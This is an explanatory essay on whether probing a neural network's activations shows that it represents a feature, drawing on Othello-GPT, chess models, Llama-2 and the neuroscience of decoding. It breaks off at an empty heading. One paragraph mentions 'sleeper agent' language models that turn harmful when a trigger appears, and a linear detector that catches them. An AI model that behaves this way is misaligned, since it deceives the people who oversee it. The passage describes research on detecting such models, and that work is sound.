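# Does decoding a feature from a neural network show that the network represents it?

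## What it means to decode a feature from a network

Decoding a feature from a neural network means predicting a fact about the world from the numbers inside the network. A researcher might give a language model the names of many cities, record its internal state for each name, and train a small program to estimate each city's latitude from those records. If the estimates are accurate for cities that weren't used to train the program, the researcher often concludes that the network represents latitude, or even that it contains a model of the world. Neuroscientists reason in the same way from brain recordings. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "represents" means, and researchers use the word in several different ways.

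### Activations, probes and interventions

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, each of which computes a number from the numbers it receives. The network's activations are the values of these units as it processes a particular input. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer computes its values from those of the layer before. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds its results to a list of running totals called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that all the components share.

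A probe is a small decoder that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from a network's activations, while the network stays frozen. For a linear probe, the researcher collects activations for many inputs with known answers, finds the weighted sum of activations that best predicts those answers, and scores it on inputs not used in training. The prediction is ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations, W and b are the numbers that training adjusts, and g either leaves the result as a number or turns it into probabilities for a set of categories.

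The held-out inputs matter because a probe with enough adjustable numbers can memorize its training examples. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) studies networks that process recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The researchers fitted each probe on one part of the data, chose its settings on a second and kept a third for a final audit. They counted a property as encoded only if the probe also did clearly better than matched probes fitted to shuffled or random answers.

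The linear probe dates from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), and five years later Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed a large literature on its uses and shortcomings. Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Some want the simplest probe available, so that a success can be attributed to the activations rather than to the probe. Others want the most expressive one, because a weak probe underestimates the information they contain, as *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recounts. Linear probes remain the usual choice because they are easy to train and, in the words of *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), "hard to confuse with a large task-solving network in their own right".

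Whether a feature can be decoded therefore always depends on the kind of probe, among other things. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the property and the dataset. They cite a network that other researchers trained on move records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a white or a black piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% in a middle layer when the probes instead classified the piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

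Unlike probing, ablation and activation patching change the network's computation, so they can provide evidence about cause and effect. In ablation, a researcher removes or scrambles the activity in part of the network, for instance by setting the activations to zero, and observes whether the output changes. If performance drops, the output depended on that part in some way. In activation patching, the researcher copies part of the activity from a run on one input into a run on another, then lets the rest of the second run proceed normally. If the output moves toward what the first input would have produced, the copied activity affected the output.

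### Vehicle and content

Interpretability researchers often use "feature" both for something inside the network and for something outside it. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* finds both uses in one well-known paper on image classifiers, which uses the word for the things that weights connect and for a cat's eyes and whiskers. Philosophers call the internal state that does the representing the vehicle, which could be the activation of a unit or a direction in the space of all activations. They call what that state represents about the world the content. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Using "feature" only for the property in the world, such as a city's latitude, removes the ambiguity.

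The distinction also separates the question of what a network represents from the question of which part of it does the representing. Probing is much better suited to the second. A researcher who trains a probe for latitude has chosen the content in advance, and learns how well it can be predicted from a candidate vehicle. The probe's score doesn't show whether another description would fit the same vehicle better.

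### A network with two hidden units

A small hypothetical network shows that a feature can be decoded from a network that does not represent it. The network receives camera images of a road junction and has two hidden units, which lie between its input and its output. The first, h1, is 1 when the traffic light is red and 0 when it is green. The second, h2, is 1 when it is raining and 0 when it is dry. The output copies h1.

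A linear probe for rain trained on both units learns a weight of 0 for h1 and 1 for h2, and is right every time. But the network doesn't use this information about rain. Setting h2 to zero, or copying its value from a rainy scene into a dry one, leaves the output the same on every input, because no connection runs from h2 to the output.

Suppose that rain and red lights tend to go together. Out of 100 scenes, 45 are rainy with a red light, 45 are dry with a green one, 5 are dry with a red one and 5 are rainy with a green one. Although h1 responds only to the light, a probe that sees only h1 can guess "rain" when h1 is 1 and "dry" otherwise, and be right in 90 scenes, compared with 50 for blind guessing.

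In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues provide measures that help distinguish these cases. They define the sensitivity of a neural response r to a property s as I(s;r)/H(s), the share of the uncertainty about s that knowing r removes. For rain, h2 scores 1 and h1 scores about 0.53. The researcher can then hold the light fixed. Among the 50 scenes with a red light, h1 is 1 whether or not it rains, so its sensitivity to rain falls to 0, while that of h2 stays at 1. Pohl and colleagues' own example is a brain response that seems to track the ripeness of apples but actually tracks their color, in a variety where the red ones tend to be ripe. The check works only if the researcher thinks of color, or of the traffic light, and has examples in which the two properties don't occur together.

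An intervention can mislead in the same way. Someone who believes h1 stands for rain might copy its value from a random rainy scene into a random dry one. The output would switch from green to red in 81% of such pairs (0.9 × 0.9), which they could easily mistake for confirmation.

### Information, usefulness, format and use

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four aspects of representation that people tend to conflate.

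An internal state carries information about a property when the two depend on each other statistically. The information is useful when it bears on the system's goals. The texture of a maze's walls is useless to a rat looking for food, but becomes useful when the rat starts looking for a place to climb out. The information is in a usable format when a later stage of the system could extract it. The state is used when it affects later stages.

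| | h1, as a state about the light | h1, as a state about rain | h2, as a state about rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries information | Completely | In part (90% accuracy) | Completely |
| Useful for reporting the light | Yes | Adds nothing once the light is known | Adds nothing once the light is known |
| Usable format | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Actually used | Yes | The unit has effects, but its job concerns the light | No |

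Format makes no difference in this network, because a classifier with one weight per unit can read everything. Format would matter if the network instead stored rain across two units that agree in dry scenes and differ in wet ones, with all four combinations of their values equally common. Neither unit alone would then carry any information about rain, but the pair would carry all of it. A linear classifier could be right in at most three of the four combinations, while a small nonlinear one could get all four right. Baker and colleagues give the retina as an example from biology. Its signals contain the information needed to identify an object, but in a form that takes the brain several further stages to untangle.

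### Three levels, and the problem of error

Baker and colleagues then sort existing ideas of representation into three levels, according to which aspects each requires. They think the levels suit different research projects, and they do not rank them.

At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and h1 and h2 both represent rain. Much of machine learning uses this notion, which lets researchers compare the mathematical properties of internal states without first settling on a definition. Its main weakness is that it gives no way to decide whether a state is wrong. In the five scenes where the light is red and the road is dry, h1 is wrong if it stands for rain but right if it stands for the light. The statistics are the same on both readings, and Level 1 depends only on the statistics. Baker and colleagues make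 the same point with prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes, so that the wearer reaches to the left for an object on the right. It seems natural to say that the wearer's visual system misrepresents where the object is, even though its states carry just as much information about the object's position as anyone else's.

For the same reason, Level 1 does not determine exactly what a state represents. At this level, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture at the same time. It is also hard to say what a state of imagination represents, since nothing in the surroundings corresponds to it.

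Level 2 requires the information to be useful for the system's goals, in a usable format, or both. Linear probing is a standard tool at this level. Processing an input can lose information about the world and never add any, but it can make the information easier to extract. Level 2 can therefore explain what a network's later layers achieve, which is puzzling if only information counts. The 2016 study that introduced linear probes found that categories became steadily easier to separate with a linear probe at deeper layers.

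Goals also set a standard of correctness. People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain area responded identically to faces and outlets, then at Level 1 it would represent "face or face-like thing" and could never be wrong. If the area's task is to recognize other people, its response to an outlet is a mistake. But the researcher supplies the task. If the junction network exists to warn of wet roads, h1 errs in the dry scenes with a red light, but if the network exists to report the light, h1 makes no error. Level 2 gives no way to choose between these tasks. It also doesn't rule out an idle state like h2, so it can at most describe how a system might work.

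Level 3 requires actual use, and h2 does not meet this standard. The evidence for use comes from interventions. For example, electrically stimulating the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds to faces, makes people see something face-like, and damage to it impairs their recognition of faces. At this level, a misrepresentation is a state that produces behavior suited to a different situation, as when a hand closes on thin air because an internal state had the effects that a real object would have had.

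Yet knowing that a state has effects does not tell us what it is about. Researchers have known for decades that part of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and drives the frog's attack on its prey, but they still disagree over whether its content is closer to "frog food" or to "small moving objects". A stroke might alter the attack too, without having any content. If the junction network's output controls a car's brakes, h1 looks like a detector of red lights, but if it controls the windshield wipers, the same unit with the same activations looks like a mediocre detector of rain. Philosophical theories of content, especially functional ones, try to explain what besides having effects gives a state its content. Level 3 also excludes states that have no effects yet, such as a foreign phrase that someone has learned by sound but will only understand later.

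### What a probe establishes and what "represents" claims

A successful probe shows that a decoder of its kind can extract information about a property P from the activations, for inputs like those in the test. If the probe is linear, a later layer could probably extract that information too. The probe's success doesn't show that any later layer does so, and Barez and colleagues list "the model uses P" among the claims that probing cannot support. They add that a low score does not prove that P is absent, since the probe may have been too weak.

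Sometimes it is enough that information can be decoded. Barez and colleagues describe work on "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger in the input sets off harmful behavior. A simple linear detector identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance. Such a detector can serve as an alarm whether or not the model uses the direction that the detector reads.

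The word "represents" has no settled meaning. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) count any decodable information as represented and treat its use in computation as a separate question. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) puts "representation" on the lowest of six levels of claim, where it requires only that some decoder beat a predictor that ignores the activations. Pohl and colleagues also expect the brain to use the information if a response represents a property. Barez and colleagues include causal relevance in their definition of a feature. The same probe result can therefore prove representation by the first two standards but not by the others.

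Many researchers seem to notice this difference. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster at which level they think about representation and at which level they publish. Some thought at a higher level than they published, and nobody reported the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but the result fits a common habit of gathering evidence about information or format and hoping to draw a conclusion about use.

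For any decoding result, we therefore need to ask which of the four aspects (information, usefulness, usable format, actual use) the successful probe establishes, and which of them we assert when we say "the network represents this."

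## The view that decoded features reveal an internal model of the world

Language models are trained to predict the next item in a sequence, and researchers disagree about what the models learn by doing so. Some think the models only store many correlations between items. Others think they learn to compute the state of the process that produces the sequence, because that state helps predict the next item. If the second group is right, a probe that recovers the state has found part of the mechanism behind the model's predictions, and little more is needed to show that the model represents the state.

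Testing this view requires knowing the exact state of the world behind each sequence, which is impossible for ordinary text. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) therefore used the board game Othello, where the "world" is the current board position.

### A network that sees only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the center. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own color, and the trapped discs change color. One move can flip discs at the far end of the board, and a disc can change color several times in a game.

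Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves from Othello games. Each move was one of 60 symbols, one for every square that players can fill. The data contained no board, colors or rules, and the symbols did not indicate that C4 is next to B4. One version was trained on about 140,000 championship games, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the random-game version's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

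Memorization could in principle explain such a score. To check, the researchers removed from the training data every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which eliminated a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on the rest still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time, on sequences absent from its training data. Some positions in the test games may have come up in training through a different order of moves, but the network receives only moves as input, not positions.

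The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would give an error rate of 47%. On the random-game network, linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than their 26.7% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. A nonlinear probe might compute the board itself from a record of the moves, and even an untrained network preserves some of that record. But the same kind of probe was wrong at least 25.4% of the time on the untrained network, so training must have changed the activations in a way that made the board much easier to read.

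### Editing the decoded board

Unit h2 in the junction network carried perfect information about rain and had no effect on the output. To find out whether the board in Othello-GPT was idle in the same way, Li and colleagues edited it. They gave the network part of a game, let the probe read the board, and picked one square whose state they wanted to change. They then adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read the altered board:

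x′ ← x − α ∂L/∂x

Here x is the list of activations, L measures the mismatch between the probe's reading and the altered board, and α is the size of each step. Editing one layer was not enough, because the next layer partly restored the original color from activations that the edit hadn't touched. The researchers repeated the edit at every later layer to prevent this.

The altered board allows a different set of legal moves. The researchers compared these with the same number of moves that the edited network rated most probable, and counted as errors both the illegal moves the network included and the legal ones it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors. The unedited network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the same altered boards.

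A further 1,000 cases used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. With the edit, the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without it. This is the study's most impressive result, since no training game could have contained a continuation from such a board. The network's later layers seem to apply something like the rules of the game to whatever board the activations describe.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

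Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in an essentially nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the probes had been trained on the wrong categories. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players in turn, and its activations encode each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc is therefore "mine" when black is to move and "theirs" one move later. Because a direction for "mine" indicates black on one move and white on the next, a linear probe, which uses the same weights on every move, can't use it to identify black discs throughout the game. A nonlinear probe can, by combining "mine" with whose turn it is. Switching to the new categories removed this problem and raised the accuracy of linear probes from 75% to over 99%.

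Editing also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" to the residual stream, as x′ = x + αp, where p is the direction and α scales it. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per position, slightly fewer than the older method, and erasing a disc left 0.02. Without edits, there were about 2.7 errors per position in both cases.

They also identified some of the components that compute the board state. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions in a sequence to later ones, and some heads in Othello-GPT attend only to one player's moves, switching between odd and even moves as the turn changes. The activations also indicate which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting this signal for a flipped disc from the activations shifted the predicted moves toward those that would be legal if the disc hadn't been flipped.

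The board doesn't account for everything, however. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often become readable in an earlier layer than the complete board does. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several mechanisms, some of which need only part of the board. Edits to the board still worked in late positions, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. (Whether such networks track positions at all, or only the legal moves, is the question of a later section.)

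Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, studied how the network gets from the state of the board to legal moves. They used small decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions, to try to predict the activity of individual units from the state of the squares. They scored the predictions by R², which is 0 for a predictor no better than always guessing the average and 1 for a perfect one. In layer 5, the trees scored above 0.7 for 913 of 2,048 units. A typical rule is that one square is empty, the next one on the diagonal is "theirs" and the one after that is "mine", which makes a move to the empty square legal.

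The researchers then silenced the units that matched such a pattern. Outside the central 16 squares, the probability of the corresponding move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, about ten times as often as when a different pattern made the same move legal. This is good evidence that these units do what the rules describe. But the move remained fairly probable in most cases, and Singh and colleagues infer that other mechanisms also contribute to its probability.

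The result also doesn't depend on one type of network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and recovered the board from all of them without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy. They regard this as much stronger evidence for the hypothesis than the earlier work. It makes an accident of architecture unlikely, but the evidence on whether a network uses the decoded board comes from the editing experiments.

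### Chess games between people

The editing technique of Nanda and colleagues worked well on the network trained on random games but poorly on the one trained on championship games. This raised the possibility that board-like activations appear only when the training data are artificial and very plentiful. Karvonen (2024) tested this in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, using 16 million chess games that people had played online. The networks received the games as text, one character at a time. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and all 100 games sampled from it differed from every training game by the tenth turn.

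Linear probes identified the contents of a square, out of 13 possibilities, with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network. Karvonen then chose a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square, while leaving the text of the game unchanged. Before the edit, only 40.5% of the network's moves were legal on a board without the piece, mostly because the network still output moves for that piece. After the edit, 92.0% were legal. The edit also made the probes' readings of some other pieces' positions less distinct.

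In human games, unlike random ones, the players also differ in skill. The transcripts don't state the players' ratings, but a linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy (69.3% on an untrained network). Karvonen computed a direction that separates strong play from weak play and added it to the activations. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the larger network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. He suggests that the random opening had led the network to classify the players as weak and predict weak moves to match. This result appeals to those who believe in world models because skill is a hidden cause of the moves rather than a fact about the board.

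### Places and dates in Llama-2

A network trained only on a board game learns only about that game. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map of the real world in Llama-2, a family of general language models. They trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations at the end of almost 40,000 place names. They also trained probes to predict the locations of places within the United States and New York City, and three kinds of dates.

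For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, R² on held-out names was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for the United States and only 0.36 for New York. It was 0.84 for the year in which historical figures died, 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books, and 0.75 for the dates of news headlines. R² was higher for larger models, and nonlinear probes did barely better than linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models learn linear representations of space and time, which they call "basic ingredients of a world model", but they did not claim to have found a model of how the world works or changes.

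They also raised an objection to their own result. Suppose the network only records which country a place is in. A probe could then learn each country's location from its training data and place every city at the center of its country. It would score well even though the network didn't encode the coordinates of any place.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country, then used them to predict the positions of places in that country. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out of the probe's training data. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction relative to the others, but not in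 the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the network itself contains the geography, and concede that a hierarchy of regions that ignores national borders could produce the same pattern.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" reports individual units that track location or date by themselves, although nobody trained those units on coordinates. The paper treats them as very strong evidence that the models use this information, which goes too far, since a model can contain a unit that tracks a property without using it. An intervention on the smallest model gives more direct support. Changing the value of one date-sensitive unit, while the model completed a sentence about when a famous work was written, changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. The effect is real, but it was demonstrated on only three titles, compared with thousands of edited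 positions in the board games. A later section considers how much of the original probe scores one can obtain from simple word statistics.

### From decoding to a model

Three general arguments connect results like these to world models, and each depends on a premise that the probe scores don't supply.

One argument appeals to generalization. A probe that succeeds on new inputs has found a stable relation between activations and the world, and a network that succeeds on new games can't be relying on a stored list. This assumes that no simpler property would explain the success equally well, which randomly chosen test data often can't establish. If the test cities are chosen at random, the probe may still be relying on each city's country, because the training set will include cities from every country. Removing a whole country from the training set tests that explanation, just as removing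 all games that open with C5 tests whether the network memorized sequences. The strength of the argument therefore depends on whether the researcher has thought of the right alternative explanation.

Another argument is based on the linear format, which later layers can easily use. Its premise is that if training has turned a tangled function of the input into a weighted sum, it did so because later layers need the result. This is a natural assumption, but confirming it takes an intervention. Gurnee and Tegmark add that a probe restricted to the few directions along which the activations vary most still ranks places and dates fairly well. They infer that the model explicitly represents these properties. This inference relies on the assumption that much of the variation in a network's activations reflects what matters for its task.

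Whether a network represents something linearly also depends on how we describe the world. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that models gravity and has a unit whose value is the square of the distance between two bodies. The unit represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. A linear probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose an unnatural description, as happened with black and white discs.

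*The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) makes the most ambitious argument, that any system that behaves intelligently in the world must contain representations. Poldrack's example is a grayscale photograph of his cat, which has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible values. The number of possible images of that size far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. No animal or machine could learn the right response to each image by trial and error, or store the responses in a table. Even a fruit fly, with about 5,600 light-sensitive cells, faces far too many possible inputs to do either.

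Yet networks with only tens of millions of adjustable numbers recognize cats in photographs that were not in their training data. Poldrack attributes this to physical laws, which allow only a tiny fraction of possible images to occur. The world is largely local, it has symmetries (a cat remains a cat when it moves to the left), and large things in it are made of smaller ones. A system can exploit these regularities if its own organization matches them. Poldrack concludes that such a system must contain internal states that correspond systematically to the structure of the world and help cause the system's behavior. He does not count merely responding to something as representing it. Cells in the pancreas respond reliably to blood sugar, but few philosophers would say that they represent it in the way the brain represents the contents of thought.

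The argument needs three premises: the situations are too numerous to memorize, successful generalization requires assumptions that fit the world, and those assumptions take the form of internal states that correspond to things in the world. The first two are hard to dispute, but the third doesn't follow from them. Image-recognition networks of the kind that Poldrack discusses apply the same weights at every location in the image. This builds into the architecture the assumption that an object keeps its identity when it moves, so no activation has to represent that assumption. The argument also doesn't establish which properties a system represents. It gives us reason to expect some structured states in Llama-2, but no particular reason to expect one that represents latitude.

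Poldrack's answer to the problem of error appeals to the system's task, as the Level 2 answer does, but he takes the task from the network's training. When tiny changes to a picture of a panda make a network classify it as a gibbon, the response is a mistake because researchers trained the network to classify objects correctly. This works well for a network's final answer but is harder to apply to a disc in Othello-GPT, because that network's training rewarded predicting moves correctly and set no standard for discs.

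### A definition with conditions against trivial cases

Three of the researchers behind Othello-GPT later tried to say exactly what a claim about a world model amounts to. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, start with a world W and an observation function α that turns states of the world into inputs, as a camera does. They split the network at some layer into two parts. The first part, f₁, turns inputs X into activations Z, and the second, f₂, turns activations into outputs Y. The activations contain a world model M if there are two simple functions, φ from the world to M and g from the activations to M, such that for every state w of the world

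g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

For a robot vacuum cleaner, W is a real living room and M is the robot's position on a floor plan. The equation holds if reading the position off the activations gives the same result as reading it off the room. In practice an approximate match is enough. The researcher has to choose in advance a class of allowed functions for each of the two readings, such as linear functions for g. Without that restriction, g could compute the position itself, and almost any network would count as containing a model of almost anything.

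This much is a formal statement of what a successful probe shows, and trivial cases can satisfy it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore add further conditions:

- A world model is learned if no comparably simple function reads M directly off the input. Otherwise the data already contained the model.
- It is emergent if no simple function reads M off the output. It would be no surprise to find sentiment inside a network whose task is to report sentiment.
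- It is causal if M determines some aspect of the output that varies, and causally complete if it determines the whole output.
- It is local if all this holds only for some states of the world, which they think is the most we can hope for in general-purpose systems.

Behavior alone doesn't settle the matter on this definition. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and it would contain no world model. (Tic-tac-toe is small enough for such a table, so Poldrack's argument doesn't apply to it.)

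The table below applies the main conditions to the three sets of experiments.

| | Othello board | Chess board | Place and time in Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple readout from activations | Yes, with "mine" and "theirs" | Yes | Yes, though weak for New York |
| Learned | Yes for the colors of discs, no for which squares are occupied | Probably | Undecided |
| Emergent | Probably, since many boards allow the same moves | Probably, for the same reason | Probably, since the task is to predict text |
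| Causal | Yes, in thousands of edited positions | Yes, with some side effects | Some evidence for dates |

A square is occupied once its symbol has appeared in the list of moves. A linear function of the input can detect this, so occupancy fails the "learned" condition. The discs' colors depend on which discs each move trapped, and no linear function of the input recovers them in general. When inputs and activations differ greatly in size, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend comparing the network with a version whose early layers are replaced by a random function. The untrained networks in the Othello and chess studies serve roughly this purpose.

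They single out the map in Llama-2 as doubtful. Word co-occurrence counts already contain a rough linear model of geography, so the map in the activations may have carried over from the text, and more work would be needed to show that the network learned it. They accept that the Othello network contains a world model but note that it also relies on brittle shortcuts. They treat such an approximate match as evidence for a world model that explains only part of the network's behavior.

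Their definition is also weaker than what many people mean by a world model. It covers the current state of the world but not how actions change that state, which a system would need to know to plan. The editing experiments have a similar limit. In both Othello and chess, the researchers changed the board and checked only the next move. They did not test whether the network would keep updating the altered board through the rest of the game, flipping or capturing the right pieces.

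## The functional view: a state represents what the system uses it for

Many philosophers would say that we learned more about representation from the editing experiments on Othello-GPT than from the probes. On a functional account, an internal state represents something because of how the system uses it, and a probe doesn't show whether or how the system uses a state.

One argument for this view is that a state can carry information about many things it doesn't represent. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets but also about which inks the printer had in stock. Nobody uses the information about ink to navigate, and the map doesn't represent it. Mutual information, the standard measure, is also symmetric, so smoke reduces our uncertainty about fire by exactly as much as fire reduces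 our uncertainty about smoke. If carrying information were sufficient for representation, the location of Paris would represent Llama-2's activations just as much as the activations represent the location. A state that merely carries information also can never be wrong, as the junction network showed.

### What fixes the content

In Fred Dretske's work of the early 1980s, a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, it is certain to be so. A state therefore can't carry false information. His later theory uses learning to explain how a state can be false. Suppose that a young bird has an internal state that occurs only when a certain bitter insect is in view, and that learning connects this state to turning away because the state occurs with the insect. The state has then acquired a control function. According to the summary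 in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024), its content is what it carried information about at the end of the learning period. If a harmless look-alike later triggers the state, its content is still that the bitter insect is present, so the state is false.

On this theory, unit h2 in the junction network represents nothing because it never acquired control over the output, even though it indicates rain perfectly. If training connected h1 to the output because h1 correlated with red lights, then h1 represents red lights. Suppose instead that engineers train the network to run a car's wipers, and h1 is the only unit it can use. Training would give h1 control of the wipers because h1 matches the rain in 90 scenes out of 100. But rain was never certain given h1, so on the strict definition h1 did not indicate rain even during training, and it is hard to see how it could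 represent rain afterwards.

In Ruth Millikan's theory, a state's content depends on its consumer, the part of the system that uses it. The content is the condition that has to hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains why the system has such a consumer. Here the consumer is the wipers, which do their job only when it is raining, so h1 represents rain and is wrong in the five dry scenes with a red light. Millikan doesn't require the state to be reliable. A bird's alarm state can mean "hawk" even if most alarms are false, because taking flight helps the bird only when there is a hawk.

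William Ramsey asks what a state must do to count as a representation, and calls this its "job description". In his view, a state that only responds to one thing and triggers another is a relay, and calling it a representation adds nothing to the explanation. He complains that researchers who call every causal step between a network's input and output a representation end up with an "utterly vacuous outlook". A map-like model qualifies because the system uses it in place of the thing itself. The model's content depends on what it stands in for and on how its parts correspond to the parts of that thing, and the model is wrong where they fail to correspond. By this standard h1 is a relay, even if it meets Dretske's and Millikan's conditions. The board in Othello-GPT is a better candidate, since later units combine the states of several squares to compute which moves are legal.

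Nicholas Shea's theory starts from the system's behavior. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) explains that a "task function" is something the system does robustly and that selection or learning has stabilized. In Shea's theory, content can come from two kinds of relation. A state may correlate with a condition in the world, as smoke does with fire, or a set of states may correspond in structure to a domain, as a map does. The content comes from whichever relation directly explains how the system succeeds at its task. In the original junction network, h1's correlation with the light explains why the output is right, and its correlation with rain adds nothing to that explanation. A state is in error when the condition it represents doesn't hold, and the error helps explain why the system fails.

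Each theory thus has a way to say that a state is wrong without asking an observer to supply the standard, which Level 2 in Baker and colleagues' scheme could not do. (Enactivists reply that having a function never gives a state any content, a charge that the next section examines.)

### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists encountered the gap between decoding and use before interpretability researchers did. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue that what they call the "decoder's dictum" is false. This is the principle that if we can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, we have strong evidence about what the pattern represents. They accept the philosophers' point that representing takes more than carrying information, but their main argument is the methodological one that we rarely know which information a classifier uses.

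Their central case is the primary visual cortex, or V1, one of the best-understood parts of the brain. Many of its cells respond to edges at a particular angle, and cells that prefer similar angles sit together in columns. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. These are usually more than 2 mm on each side, which is too coarse to resolve the columns. Yet a linear classifier can decode the tilt of a striped pattern from the voxels.

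Nobody is sure how the classifier decodes orientation from the voxels. Some voxels may happen to contain slightly more cells that prefer one orientation than cells that prefer another. Or the classifier may use a large-scale bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the displayed image. In the last two cases, it isn't detecting the columns at all. V1 does represent orientation, so the dictum is correct here, but the decoding result may have little to do with why it is correct.

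Decoding accuracy is a misleading guide to which brain area represents motion. Most cells in area V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half the cells in V1 are sensitive to motion. But when Seymour and colleagues decoded the direction of motion from fMRI, they reached 86% accuracy in V1 and only 65% in V5/MT+.

Ritchie and colleagues also reconstruct the reasoning that makes the dictum attractive. The brain stores information in the joint activity of many neurons, and a single later neuron can read it by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. A linear classifier also takes a weighted sum, so it seems a fair stand-in for the brain's own decoding. Many researchers reject nonlinear classifiers because they could extract information that no neuron could. Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear classifier will also use any difference between two conditions that a weighted sum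 can pick up, whether or not the brain uses it.

Ritchie and colleagues list prominent papers that rely on the dictum, in answer to the defense that no working scientist believes it. One of these papers defines a property as "explicitly represented" if a linear combination of neural activities can read it out. The motion results count against another defense, which restricts the dictum to the regions where decoding works best. Poor decoding isn't good evidence that a representation is absent, either. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao couldn't use fMRI to decode the identity of faces from an area of the macaque brain whose individual neurons strongly encode it.

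A more promising defense requires the decoded information to predict behavior. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher asked people to tell shapes apart while in a scanner. The researchers could decode the shape's category from the lateral occipital complex when people answered correctly but not when they made mistakes. In earlier visual areas, decoding didn't depend on whether people were right, which suggests that only the later area's information drives the answers. Ritchie and colleagues consider this valuable evidence but not enough. A region's information can predict behavior because it correlates with information the brain uses, even if the brain doesn't use the region's information in that form.

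As a remedy, Ritchie and colleagues propose connecting behavior with the geometry of the activity, through a psychological model of how people make the judgment. For example, people respond faster to clear cases than to borderline ones. If a classifier draws a boundary between animals and objects in the space of activity patterns, then patterns farther from the boundary should go with faster responses, and two studies by Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues found that they do. Other researchers test whether images that people judge to be similar also evoke similar activity. Ritchie and colleagues present such results as the way forward, not as proof of representation. That caution seems right, because if one brain region drove the judgments and another held a copy of its activity that played no part in them, the two would have the same geometry and would predict reaction times equally well.

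The voxel problem doesn't arise in artificial networks, because a researcher can record every activation exactly and later layers receive the same numbers that the probe does. But a linear probe can still pick up information that the network doesn't use, just as a decoder can with a brain, since the probe's weights needn't resemble those of any later layer. Researchers can check for this by changing the network's state and running it again, which is rarely possible with human brains.

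### Harding's three criteria

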